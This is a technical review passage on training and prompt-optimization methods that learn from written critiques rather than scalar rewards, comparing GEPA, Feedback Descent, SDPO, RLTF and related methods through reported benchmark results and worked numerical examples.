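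In one set of tests, GPT-4o criticized and rewrote prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5 over 12 rounds, with three training questions per round. A new prompt replaced the old one only if it did better on separate validation questions. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, from 72.9% to 81.1% on grade-school mathematics, and from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words. DSPy, a rival system that adds worked examples to the prompt and chooses them by score, reached 84.9% on counting objects and matched the critique method on the other two tasks.

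The validation test could produce much of this improvement by itself. Suppose a rewrite made without a critique has a 10% chance of being better than the original prompt. Over 12 rounds, there is a 72% chance that at least one rewrite will be better, and an accurate test will keep it. If good critiques raise the chance per rewrite to 30%, the chance of at least one better rewrite rises to 99%. The process usually ends with a better prompt with or without critiques, so an improved prompt is weak evidence that the critiques pointed in the right direction.

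### Directions a program can calculate

Nie and colleagues avoided this problem in an early experiment by using tasks with a known direction of improvement. They ran it in the summer of 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long outdated. The models had to find the lowest point of each of four standard two-variable test functions (Booth, McCormick, Rosenbrock and Six-Hump Camel). Each setting had 10 trials of 10 steps, and the models had access to their earlier guesses and the resulting values.

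The Booth function, (x + 2y − 7)² + (2x + y − 5)², has its lowest point at (1, 3) and illustrates the kinds of feedback. For a guess of (0, 0), directional feedback gives the slopes of the reward, 34 in x and 38 in y, so both numbers should increase. Non-directional feedback names only the coordinate to change, presumably y because its slope is larger. In a third setting, a language model read the past guesses and values and wrote its own advice, which Nie and colleagues call synthetic feedback. In a fourth, the only feedback was the values.

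Directional feedback helped both models, and their final guesses were about as good as those of ordinary gradient descent with a small fixed step. Synthetic feedback was less useful than the true slopes but better than none. This feedback contained no information beyond the values, so the improvement must have come from analyzing those values more carefully. GPT-4 ended farther from the lowest point than GPT-3.5 did. Nie and colleagues suspect this is because each model chose its own step sizes and had only 10 steps.

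These results show that a language model can use a correct direction. They are weaker evidence about critiques, because a program calculated the slopes exactly and supplied their sizes as well as their signs.

The same researchers then optimized prompts for writing poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables per line. The reward was the share of lines with the right count, and the directional feedback consisted of a line's count and an instruction to add or remove syllables. Over 10 rounds, their method reliably found better prompts and compared favorably with Reflexion, in which a model revises its work after criticizing its own mistakes. Unlike Reflexion, however, their method accepts an edit only if the average reward rises (its formula also allows a tie). This rule alone keeps the measured reward from falling, even if every critique is useless.

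### A verdict to choose and a reason to edit

Feedback Descent, a method by Lee and colleagues, keeps a new version of a text only if a judge prefers it. The judge also writes a reason for each verdict, and the editing model reads the accumulated reasons, including those for rejected versions, before it proposes the next version. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this process has no convergence guarantee like that of gradient descent, because the reasons are approximate and sometimes contradict one another.

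The most striking results in Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, the researchers' own summary, come from designing molecules. The model writes each molecule as a string of characters, aiming for one that binds strongly to a target protein and has the general properties of a drug. The summary compares two candidates with scores of 5.037 and 4.236. The first scores higher overall but binds more weakly because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would attach it to the target. A promising next step is to keep the first molecule's frame and add the amine, but nobody could guess that from the two scores.

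After 1,000 rounds on each of six proteins, Feedback Descent reached an average score of 9.91. REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for designing molecules, reached 8.90, and the best specialized competitor reached 9.46. The best molecules in a database of about 260,000 compounds averaged 9.89. According to Stanford AI Lab, REINVENT needed 3.8 times as many binding simulations as Feedback Descent. TextGrad, which bases each edit on the latest molecule alone, averaged 7.89. All these scores come from simulations rather than laboratory tests.

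Lee and colleagues also had models draw pictures by writing code. After five rounds, the drawings won 50% to 100% of comparisons against drawings from a model that had seen the judging criteria but received no feedback, depending on subject and style. The same model, GPT-5-mini, apparently guided the edits and picked the winners, so these rates measure how well the drawings satisfied that one judge.

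### Edited prompts against reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) compares critique-driven prompt editing directly with training on scalar rewards. Its method, also called GEPA, keeps a pool of prompts. In each round it picks one, runs it on three training questions, and shows a language model the answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler error messages. The model then writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the old one on the same three questions, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. GEPA is more likely to pick prompts that have the top score on many individual validation questions, even if their average score is mediocre.

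GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, trained the weights of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, with 24,000 attempts per task. GEPA left the weights unchanged and used 1,839 to 7,051 attempts. Lee and colleagues later ran Feedback Descent on four of the six tasks and reused the other methods' results. The table gives test scores in percent.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Feedback Descent |
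|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.8 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | – |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | – |

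GEPA outscored GRPO on five tasks and by about 6 points on average, but scored lower on AIME-2025. With GPT-4.1 mini, Feedback Descent averaged 66.6% and GEPA 67.0% on the four tasks they share.

This is good evidence that editing prompts can be an efficient alternative to reinforcement learning. It is harder to interpret as a comparison of critiques with scalar rewards, because one method edits instructions and the other changes weights. GRPO also ended slightly below the original prompt on IFBench, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. Both prompt editors, GEPA and Feedback Descent, also rely on scores. GEPA uses most of its attempts for validation, which determines which prompts are kept but provides no critiques. To produce Feedback Descent's written reasons, a program sorts the training questions by which of two prompts answered them correctly. A model then guesses what distinguishes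 the groups, and only guesses that pass a statistical test are passed to the model that edits the prompt.

Testing can also use up a small budget. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that with 250 calls, 15 of 21 GEPA runs returned the original five-word prompt unchanged. With 1,000 calls, only 5% did. GEPA's quick test on three questions uses few calls but is unreliable. If each answer independently has a 50% chance of passing, an edit with no effect still scores higher than the old prompt 34% of the time. *AdaGEPA* (2026) also warns that an edit can pass this test and still do no better than the prompt it revised on the full validation set.

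### Feedback with the wrong answers

If critiques guide edits as gradients guide training, false feedback should lead to worse prompts. Melcer and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (calculations with invented operators). Each run had 10 rounds of edits, with three training questions per round. In some runs, the feedback was based on comparing the model's answers with deliberately wrong ones. These were the next option in the list for GPQA, random truth values for Web of Lies, and a number within 10 of the correct result for arithmetic.

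In the unvalidated settings, with 30 runs each, every edit replaced the previous prompt. In the validated settings, with 5 runs each, the system wrote three candidates at a time and accepted the best only if it beat the current prompt on validation questions. Wrong answers did not significantly lower test accuracy in any of the 12 comparisons, which covered three datasets, two ways of writing the edits and both kinds of setting. Leaving out the answers did lower accuracy on Web of Lies in the unvalidated settings.

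Melcer and colleagues think the edits mostly fix the format of answers and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, staying within the length limit and not giving up with "unknown". Feedback that gives the wrong answer can lead to the same edits. If a model runs out of space before answering, feedback that the answer was 17 still shows that it should have finished with a number, even if the correct number was 14. Asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any questions or answers also raised accuracy on GPQA and arithmetic. But feedback did better than this blind improvement on arithmetic and, in the unvalidated setting, on Web of Lies.

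One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from a false critique. The model had answered "unknown" for all three characters in a puzzle, and an AI critic objected that all three were telling the truth, although one character's status was impossible to determine. The critique led to an instruction that these puzzles always have definite answers. This is untrue, but it raised the model's accuracy because the model said "unknown" far too often. When the feedback included the correct answers, the edits usually added a milder warning, which the model often failed to follow. In the convergence theory's terms, the false critique pointed in a direction that increased J.

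Other optimized prompts fit this reading. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reproduces a prompt whose most important rule is never to return an empty answer. The prompt also tells the model to guess when unsure and not to overthink. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful prompts and found that format can have large effects on scores. Adding trivia about honey and the Nile cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most answers then ended with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number.

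The experiments found no harm from wrong answers, but this is only moderately strong evidence that there was none. A comparison with 30 runs per setting would detect a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) 79% of the time, but one with 5 runs would detect it only 12% of the time. Either comparison could miss smaller effects. The experiments used one model and no coding or tool-use tasks, and the main runs were short.

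Melcer and colleagues also tried 100 rounds of editing, with five runs per configuration, and the resulting prompts still did not lead the model to give the wrong answers. This is unsurprising for the puzzles and arithmetic, where the errors were random and no short rule could reproduce them. The GPQA result is more informative, because an instruction to pick the option after the correct one could in principle have reproduced the errors.

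### Gains from selection, memory and facts

In several experiments, part of the improvement came from parts of the loop other than the critiques. When Melcer and colleagues repeated one Web of Lies setting with more runs, testing five candidates per round gave a significant advantage over accepting every edit, but testing one did not. At least in this setting, testing seems to have helped mainly by giving the system more chances to find a good prompt, and less by blocking bad ones.

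Which prompt gets edited also matters. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points over the original prompt. When Agrawal and colleagues made it always edit the prompt with the best average score, and changed nothing else, the gain fell to 6.1 points. About half the improvement therefore depended on GEPA's own selection rule, which uses only scores.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, studied the effect of building on earlier edits in 1,750 runs on nine tasks. They compared runs in which each edit starts from the best prompt or program so far with runs in which each edit starts from the original. Building on the best version raised accuracy by an average of 23.8 percentage points across seven tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. Accuracy was 15.7 points higher when edits built on the best version using only four failures per round than when they restarted from the original using a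 summary of every failure. Solved problems drop out of the list of failures, so showing only a few per round still exposes new errors over several rounds. As Yang and Shi acknowledge, the design favors building on earlier edits because most of the tasks require rules that the original prompt or program leaves out.

Yang and Shi's results on Banking77, a set of customer questions for a bank, suggest that feedback can be valuable for the facts it contains. The model had to sort questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. GEPA, which instructs its editing model to copy such facts into the prompt, reached 66.4% accuracy. Yang and Shi's simpler loop reached 37.2%, which rose to 85.6% after they added one sentence with the same instruction. Adding that sentence lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on a translation task whose original prompt already listed the categories. A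 category name is necessary information, but it is not a direction such as "shorter" or "less technical".

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, asked how much the editing model gains from seeing examples. They tested nine strategies on five datasets with Qwen3.5-9B. Showing the editing model only failed attempts raised accuracy by 8.0 points on average. Showing it no examples, but testing its edits on a few, raised accuracy by about 4.5 points. Nearly all the advantage of seeing failures came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose by 33.7 points. On the other four datasets, editing from failures gained 1.5 points on average and editing without examples gained 2.5. With only one run per strategy and dataset, these smaller differences are weak evidence, but the large gain on mathematics is hard to attribute to selecting among edits alone.

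Feedback on successes seems to be less useful than feedback on failures. *STEVE* (2026) reports that critiques of failures raised accuracy, while critiques of correct answers lowered it below its starting point. This fits the suspicion that a critic required to comment on every answer will find faults where there are none. Editing also became unstable over many rounds when it used only hard examples.

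### Controls for direction

An experiment that tests whether a critique's direction matters has to change the direction and keep everything else the same. For the critique "cut the last two sentences", a *reversed* version would ask for two more sentences, which concerns the same attribute and is just as specific. If edits based on the reversed critique do worse than edits based on "the length is wrong", the direction has an effect beyond drawing attention to length. If they do just as well, the direction probably has no such effect.

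Other controls test other possible causes. A *shuffled* critique, taken from a different attempt, has the right style and amount of detail but the wrong target. An irrelevant remark of the same length tests whether any extra text helps. A score alone shows what the critique adds to a scalar reward. Every version needs the same starting text, number of candidates, test and computing budget. Researchers also have to check that the editing model followed the critique, because a capable model may ignore advice that is obviously backward.

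It would help to evaluate the edits before the test discards the bad ones. Suppose 30% of edits based on true critiques improve the prompt, compared with 10% of edits based on reversed ones. About 62 independent edits of each kind would be enough to detect this difference 80% of the time, provided each edit is scored on enough new questions to tell whether it helped. Comparing complete optimization runs is less efficient, because selection can make both kinds of run end with a good prompt.

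Lee and colleagues' molecule experiments include some of these controls. Shuffling the reasons between molecules lowered the average score from 9.91 to 7.81, slightly below the 8.13 of a search that proposed many molecules without feedback. Giving only the verdict on whether each new molecule was better lowered it to 8.17. In 81% of 400 comparisons, an AI judge found that the new molecule followed its true feedback more closely than a scrambled alternative. These results are strong evidence that the content of the feedback mattered.

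It is less clear that the directional advice mattered, because the feedback also contained measured properties, simulation results and comparisons with known drugs, and shuffling removes these facts along with the advice. The scores also did not fall steadily as more of the reasons were shuffled. On the three proteins tested, the average score was 10.1 with no shuffling, 8.9 with a quarter shuffled, 9.3 with half and 7.3 with all.

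*SRPO* (2026) reports a similar result for competition mathematics. Models given reflections written for other problems, such as advice about modular arithmetic for a geometry problem, did no better than the baseline. An AI evaluator judged that 78% to 91% of the matched reflections contained relevant information, compared with 8% to 15% of the mismatched ones, so this control removes facts as well as direction.

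These results seem to conflict with Melcer and colleagues' experiments, in which wrong answers did no harm, but the tasks differ. A critique of a molecule or a solution applies to the text the model is about to revise, so a mismatched critique is useless. A critique of one answer, however, improves a prompt only if its lesson also applies to other questions. Such lessons may be mostly about format and habits, which wrong answers can also convey.

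## Critiques that train a model's weights

Lessons written into a prompt help only while the prompt is in use, and they all have to fit in it. Training the weights removes both limits, but a developer then has to turn a written critique of an answer into changes to billions of parameters.

In *imitation learning from language feedback* (ILF), which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues developed by 2023, a model writes an answer, receives a critique and writes a revision. Training then makes the revision more likely as a reply to the original question, without the critique in the prompt. If the model revises its seventy-word answer about autumn leaves to twenty-five words, it learns to give the short answer at once. But it learns to imitate every word of the revision, including any new mistakes and words unrelated to the critique.

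### One answer, two sets of probabilities

*Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), the method of Hübotter and colleagues, needs no written revision. Each update has four steps:

1. The model answers a question several times.
2. The environment returns feedback on each answer, such as an error message.
3. The same model receives the question again with the feedback in its prompt, and computes how likely each token of its original answer now is.
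4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities toward these new ones.

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In SDPO, the two are the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is that it has the feedback in its prompt. The loss is

L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

where x is the question, f is the feedback and y_<t is the part of the answer before position t. The KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q), measures how far two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Each update treats the teacher's probabilities as constants. Otherwise training could also lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

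Reducing this loss amounts to following a policy gradient in which every possible next token has its own advantage:

A_t(token) = log π(token | x, f, y_<t) − log π(token | x, y_<t)

Tokens that the feedback makes more likely have a positive advantage. GRPO instead gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus its group's average reward.

Suppose the feedback on the seventy-word answer is "Too long; stop after the sentence about chlorophyll," and two of the eight answers in the group passed. The group's average reward is then 0.25, so this failed answer has a GRPO advantage of −0.25. The probabilities in the table are invented.

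| Position | Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | "chlorophyll" (written) | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |
| After the chlorophyll sentence | Start another sentence (written) | 90% | 20% | −1.50 | −0.25 |
| After the chlorophyll sentence | End the answer (not written) | 10% | 80% | +2.08 | – |

GRPO penalizes the correct word "chlorophyll" as much as the decision to ramble on. Over many answers these errors cancel, because "chlorophyll" also appears in answers that pass. SDPO does not penalize the word, and it raises the probability of ending the answer, even though the model did not sample that option. One gradient step of size 1 on that choice raises the probability of stopping from 10% to about 13%. If all eight answers had failed, GRPO would have made no update, while SDPO would have made the same update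 as before.

The critique gives the direction in which to change the answer, but not the size of the change. In SDPO, the size of the update depends on how much the critique changes the model's predictions. The updates also shrink as the student learns from the feedback, so they don't overshoot the way signSGD's fixed-size steps do.

The drawback is that training moves the model toward the teacher's probabilities, which need not be the best ones. If the teacher stayed fixed in this example, the update would vanish once the model stopped at the right place 80% of the time. GRPO would keep raising the pass rate, which would still have a slope of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at that point. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates of the gradient of expected reward, while GRPO's are unbiased. They also show that SDPO's loss resembles a standard form of reinforcement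 learning in which each token's reward is the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives it, so the method still uses a scalar, but one the model computes from the feedback.

### Results on programming problems

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems, and Qwen3-8B, which initially solved 27.9% of them. The feedback resembled that of a coding website, such as a report of a division by zero in line 73 and the input that caused it. After 80 training steps, Hübotter and colleagues measured an accuracy of 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, averaged over three runs. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The extra pass to compute the teacher's probabilities adds little time, because a computer can process all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel.

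Training used a random half of each problem's tests and validation used all of them, apparently on the same 131 problems. The scores are therefore better evidence of how fast each method teaches a model to solve a particular set of problems than of how well it teaches programming in general.

SDPO also did better than a method similar to ILF. When Hübotter and colleagues had the teacher write new answers and trained the student to imitate the successful ones, accuracy reached 42.7%, and the method used twice as many generated answers per step as SDPO. Judging the student's own tokens seems to work better than giving it finished text to copy, at least in this setting.

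### How much of the gain comes from the feedback

SDPO differs from GRPO in what information goes into an update and in how finely the update distinguishes between tokens. To separate these effects, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in it received the same number, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but still clearly better than GRPO. Feedback can therefore help even when it is reduced to one number per answer, presumably because that number can differ between two failed attempts that both receive a reward of 0.

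The feedback in these runs included more than error messages. If any attempt in a group passed the tests, the teacher's prompt included it as a correct solution. The next table compares the kinds of feedback by accuracy, in percent. The teacher's accuracy is measured on new answers it wrote before any training.

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after 60 steps |
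|---|---|---|
| Error messages | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| The model's own successful solutions | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the original attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Picking out a successful solution requires knowing which attempts passed, which is the same information the pass/fail reward provides. Only the first row comes close to training on critiques alone, and its 39.9% is slightly below the 41.2% that GRPO reached with 20 more steps. Even this version includes the information in the scalar reward, because an error message shows that the attempt failed.

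Solutions and error messages complement each other. The standard prompt includes the error message only when no attempt in the group has passed, so solutions cover the problems that the model can sometimes solve, and error messages cover those on which GRPO has no gradient. Adding the original attempt to the prompt made results worse. The teacher tended to repeat the attempt, and the student explored fewer alternatives.

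Another experiment, on science questions and tool-use tasks, used no critiques. The only feedback was a successful attempt from the same group, if there was one. SDPO averaged 70.2% across two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were less than a third as long, though GRPO did better on biology with both models. Since both methods had only pass/fail results, SDPO's lead comes from using the scalar reward more efficiently. Some of its 7.6-point lead on LiveCodeBench probably has the same source, rather than coming from feedback in words.

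### A teacher that can misread

SDPO relies on the model to identify which tokens the feedback concerns. Larger models do this better, and in the Qwen3 family SDPO's lead over GRPO grew from slight at the smallest sizes to large at 8 billion parameters. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older and weaker model. They also warn that a model trained with SDPO may learn nothing from misleading feedback. In later experiments, self-distillation failed in other settings too.

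Mixing in GRPO's advantages compensates for a weak teacher. A mixture with 90% of the weight on GRPO clearly improved on SDPO for the 0.6-billion-parameter model but was slightly worse for the 8-billion-parameter one. This fits a trade-off between bias and noise. A weak model interprets the feedback so unreliably that adding an unbiased reward helps, even if that reward is noisy. A strong model interprets the feedback well enough that the reward adds mostly noise.

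Because teacher and student share their weights, a misreading can also feed on itself. Training toward the misreading changes the teacher, which then judges the next answers. With no safeguard, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Hübotter and colleagues tried three ways to hold the teacher back:

- Keeping the teacher at its initial weights gave a best accuracy of 48.8%.
- Moving the teacher's weights 1% of the way toward the student's at each step gave 49.3%.
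- Combining the initial and current teachers' predictions, with 99% of the weight on the initial one, gave 50.6%.

The frozen teacher did almost as well as the others, so most of the gain came from the model's initial ability to interpret feedback. The student still became more accurate than this teacher, which is possible because the teacher only has to recognize a mistake in an answer, not write a correct one.

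### Revisions with a score

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) return to training on written revisions, but weight them by reward. In their first method, RLTF-SD, a model answers, receives a critique and revises. Training then makes the revision more likely as a first answer, in proportion to the revision's reward minus the average reward of the first answers.

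Subtracting the average reward of the first answers avoids a problem with GRPO's usual baseline, the average reward of the revisions. If good critiques lead to a correct revision 90% of the time, all eight revisions in a group are correct 43% of the time. Each would then have an advantage of zero, and the model would learn nothing from its best examples. With the first-answer baseline, the updates continue until the first answers are correct too.

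The revisions also come from a model that could see the critique, so they are not a fair sample of its unaided answers. An unbiased estimate requires weighting each revision by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio compounds across tokens, so if the two probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction at every token, the weight for a 200-token revision is about 17,000 or 1/17,000. Song and colleagues found that leaving out the correction gave steadier training and better results, because in runs of this length the noise from these weights did more harm than the bias.

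Song and colleagues' second method, RLTF-FM, keeps ordinary reinforcement learning on the answers and also trains the model to predict the critiques. The added task doesn't require the model to follow a critique, but predicting what is wrong with a failed answer lets the model learn from attempts that would otherwise contribute little. They argue that this improves internal representations that a rare reward hardly changes.

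Llama 3.1 8B learned from critiques by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. On Knights and Knaves, a set of puzzles about who is lying, its accuracy without critiques rose from 5.8% to 80.2% with RLTF-SD and 88.0% with RLTF-FM, compared with 37.3% for GRPO. Gains in mathematics were much smaller. With one of the two training sets, GRPO reached 52.6% on the MATH500 benchmark, and the two RLTF methods reached 54.8% and 56.7%. Training that rewarded both the first answer and the revision, but used neither RLTF method, reached only 35.2% on Knights and Knaves, so a model can learn to use critiques and still do poorly when it doesn't have them. Feedback Descent, which does not change the weights, scored 5.5%.

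Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. RLTF-SD then did considerably worse, which is good evidence that critiques add something to a pass/fail verdict. But as with the shuffled critiques of molecules, the critiques may have supplied facts rather than direction, especially since the critic had almost thirty times as many parameters as the learner.

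*Critique-GRPO* combines revisions and scores in a similar way, training on the first answers and the revisions together. It is motivated by results from a model that had stopped improving when trained on rewards. The model repaired about 2% of its failed solutions when told only that they were wrong, and still about 2% when also given the correct final answer. With a step-by-step critique of each solution, it repaired about 36%. Knowing the correct answer apparently didn't help the model unless it also knew where its reasoning had gone wrong, although a critique of each step may also give away the method.

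The conference abstract *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* reports that the method works even when the model writes its own critiques, with a gain of 16.7 percentage points over GRPO on AIME 2024. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to five problems. The result is still notable because a model that critiques itself cannot be learning facts from a stronger critic.

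### Critiques as marks on the text

The critic can also mark which phrases in an answer are good or poor. In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write critiques and list the good and poor phrases in each answer, then trained a smaller model to do the same. Each token gets a reward of +1 if it is in a good phrase, −1 if it is in a poor one, and 0 otherwise. They trained the policy on these rewards with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

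After this training, Llama 3.1 8B solved an average of 66.1% of problems across four programming benchmarks, compared with 62.5% after PPO with one score per answer. On summaries of Reddit posts, ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary, was 0.291, compared with 0.262. ILF did about as well as ordinary PPO, with 62.3% on the programming problems and 0.259 on the summaries.

GPT-4o's written reasoning matters even though the policy never sees it, because it improves the marks used to train the policy. When GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining its judgment, the programming average fell to 59.2%, below that of ordinary PPO.

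This conversion keeps the location of a problem but loses the direction of the repair. A −1 on a phrase makes it less likely without specifying a replacement. Omissions are harder to handle because missing text has no tokens to mark. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out an author's fear of rejection, but the marks fall on two phrases the summary does contain, "first time author" and "finding a good editor". In the coffee example, Text2Grad would turn "too hot" into "the temperature is wrong". The result is still a scalar reward, though a more fine-grained one derived from a critique.

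### Training on the feedback an answer received

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the feedback on an answer before the question and train the model to write that answer. The model learns which kinds of answers receive praise and which receive complaints. To get a good answer, a user starts the prompt with praise, such as "Correct and clear; concise reasoning." Luo and colleagues call the trained model a *feedback-conditional policy*.

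Perfect training would give the distribution

π(answer | question, feedback) ∝ π_ref(answer | question) · P(feedback | question, answer)

where π_ref is the original model. Suppose that model gives the short, passing answer 25% of the time, and that the critic writes "correct and concise" about 90% of short answers and 5% of long ones. With that praise in the prompt, the model gives the short answer 0.225/(0.225 + 0.0375) = 86% of the time. If the critic praised both kinds equally often, the figure would stay at 25%.

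A second stage repeats the process online. The model generates new answers with praise in its prompt, the critic comments on them, and the model trains on these pairs of answers and comments. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.0% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using numerical scores from the same critic (GPT-5-nano), reached 38.4%. The two results are too close to show which method is better.

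The loss contains no scalar reward, but the experiment still used scalar rewards to prepare its data. For the first stage, Luo and colleagues discarded problems on which all eight sampled answers were correct or all were wrong, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining problem. They also used the critic's numerical scores to choose the praise for the prompts. The paper's claim that it needs no verifier or data filtering is therefore too strong for this experiment, though a developer could presumably choose the praise by hand.

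The method also doesn't need directional feedback. The formula works just as well if the critic writes only "pass" or "fail", as long as the choice depends on the quality of the answer. A model trained on the complaint that an answer is too long learns what a too-long answer looks like. Whether it also learns to write better answers depends on how it generalizes from complaints to praise. The model does learn the difference between the two, since its accuracy on MATH500 was 68.5% with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism.

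In the second stage, praise for concise answers made the answers shorter and shorter and training unstable, until Luo and colleagues removed all praise that mentioned length. When a model is praised for brevity and then trained on its own brief answers, nothing limits how short they become. The remark "shorter" was useful for a seventy-word answer, but here it became a constant bias toward brevity.

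### A critic that forecasts in words

In tasks with many steps, such as customer service, a mistake may cause trouble only much later. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model, the critic, to predict in words what will happen after an action and judge whether the action is good. In one example, an agent is about to change one item in a customer's order. The critic predicts that the customer will ask for a second change, which the system will refuse because it allows only one. The agent revises its action and first asks whether the customer wants to change anything else. Training then makes the revised action more likely.

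The critic learns from single steps. After each action, the model observes what happened next and writes a new forecast from that point. It combines the observation and the new forecast into an improved forecast for the original situation, then trains on that text. The improved forecast also incorporates the task reward, so the text replaces the usual numerical estimate of an action's value but not the reward.

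With Qwen2.5-7B, this method resolved 42% of retail cases on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, compared with 32% for GRPO. With the larger QwQ-32B, it resolved 56%, compared with GRPO's 49%. It had no clear advantage over the alternatives in mathematics, where each problem is a single step, with no later steps to forecast.

Hong and colleagues claim a proof that the method converges to an optimal policy. The proof makes four main assumptions:

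1. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation.
2. Combining an observation with a forecast in words changes the model's internal representation in the same way as adding discounted future features to present ones.
3. The critiques of all possible actions can be ranked from worst to best.
4. A revised action never has a worse critique than the original.

The first two assumptions imply that the representation converges to the discounted sum of future features, which determines the action's true value. The rest of the argument has gaps. The proof defines a conversion from critiques to values but does not show that a more favorable critique always means a higher value. The fourth assumption holds even if every revision repeats the original action, and then the policy never improves. To reach the optimum, the revisions must find the best available action. Hong and colleagues expect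 this to happen after many rounds of revision, but their experiments used only one round.

The experiments did not converge either. As training went on, the model became worse at following the instructions for forecasting and revising, and in every run the score eventually collapsed to zero. Hong and colleagues stopped training before that point. A penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but this brought little further gain.

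### Where a score remains

The next table compares each method with a baseline trained on scalar rewards. The results come from different models and tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the critique becomes | Result, with reward-only baseline | Where a score remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | A revision to imitate | 62.3% vs. 62.5% (programming) | Not in the loss; some versions use one to select revisions |
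| SDPO, error messages only | An advantage for every token | 39.9% vs. 41.2% (LiveCodeBench, 60 vs. 80 steps) | None, though the message reveals the failure |
| SDPO, full version | An advantage for every token | 48.8% vs. 41.2% (LiveCodeBench) | Pass/fail results select the solutions shown to the teacher |
| RLTF-SD | A revision to learn from | 80.2% vs. 37.3% (Knights and Knaves) | Rewards weight the revisions |
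| RLTF-FM | Text to predict | 88.0% vs. 37.3% (Knights and Knaves) | Rewards train the answers |
| Critique-GRPO | A revision to learn from | 16.7 points above GRPO (AIME 2024) | Rewards weight answers and revisions |
| Text2Grad | +1, 0 or −1 for every token | 66.1% vs. 62.5% (programming) | The marks are scores |
| Feedback-conditional policy | A condition in the prompt | 38.7% vs. 38.4% (mathematics) | Not in the loss; scores select answers and praise |
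| Natural Language Actor-Critic | A revised action to imitate | 42% vs. 32% (τ-bench retail) | Rewards enter the critic's training target |

The methods that beat their baselines by a large margin all use a score somewhere, while those that keep the score out of the weight update roughly match their baselines. This pattern is only suggestive, because few of these experiments were designed to remove the score completely.

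### Learning before the first success

A pass/fail reward gives no gradient on problems the model has never solved, so these problems are a natural test of feedback in words. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine LiveCodeBench problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts. They trained the model on one problem at a time, updating its weights with SDPO after every 16 attempts. Until the first success, the updates could use only the error messages.

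Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts by the unchanged model. A third method, which kept the weights fixed and accumulated the feedback in the model's prompt, found a solution in 35.6%, perhaps because the prompt filled up after about a thousand attempts and the oldest feedback had to be dropped. GRPO would do no better than independent attempts here.

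The advantage was uneven, with SDPO needing fewer attempts on average than independent sampling on five of the nine problems and more on the other four. With five runs per problem, these differences are uncertain. Hübotter and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of the three methods had solved. SDPO was the only method to solve one of the nine, first solving it after 321 attempts.

The untrained model solved none of the nine problems when it retried after one round of feedback, so the error messages did not simply give the solutions away. SDPO used that same model as its first teacher, which means the teacher's judgments about individual tokens could lead toward solutions it could not yet write.

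## Where critique-driven training fails and what reward adds

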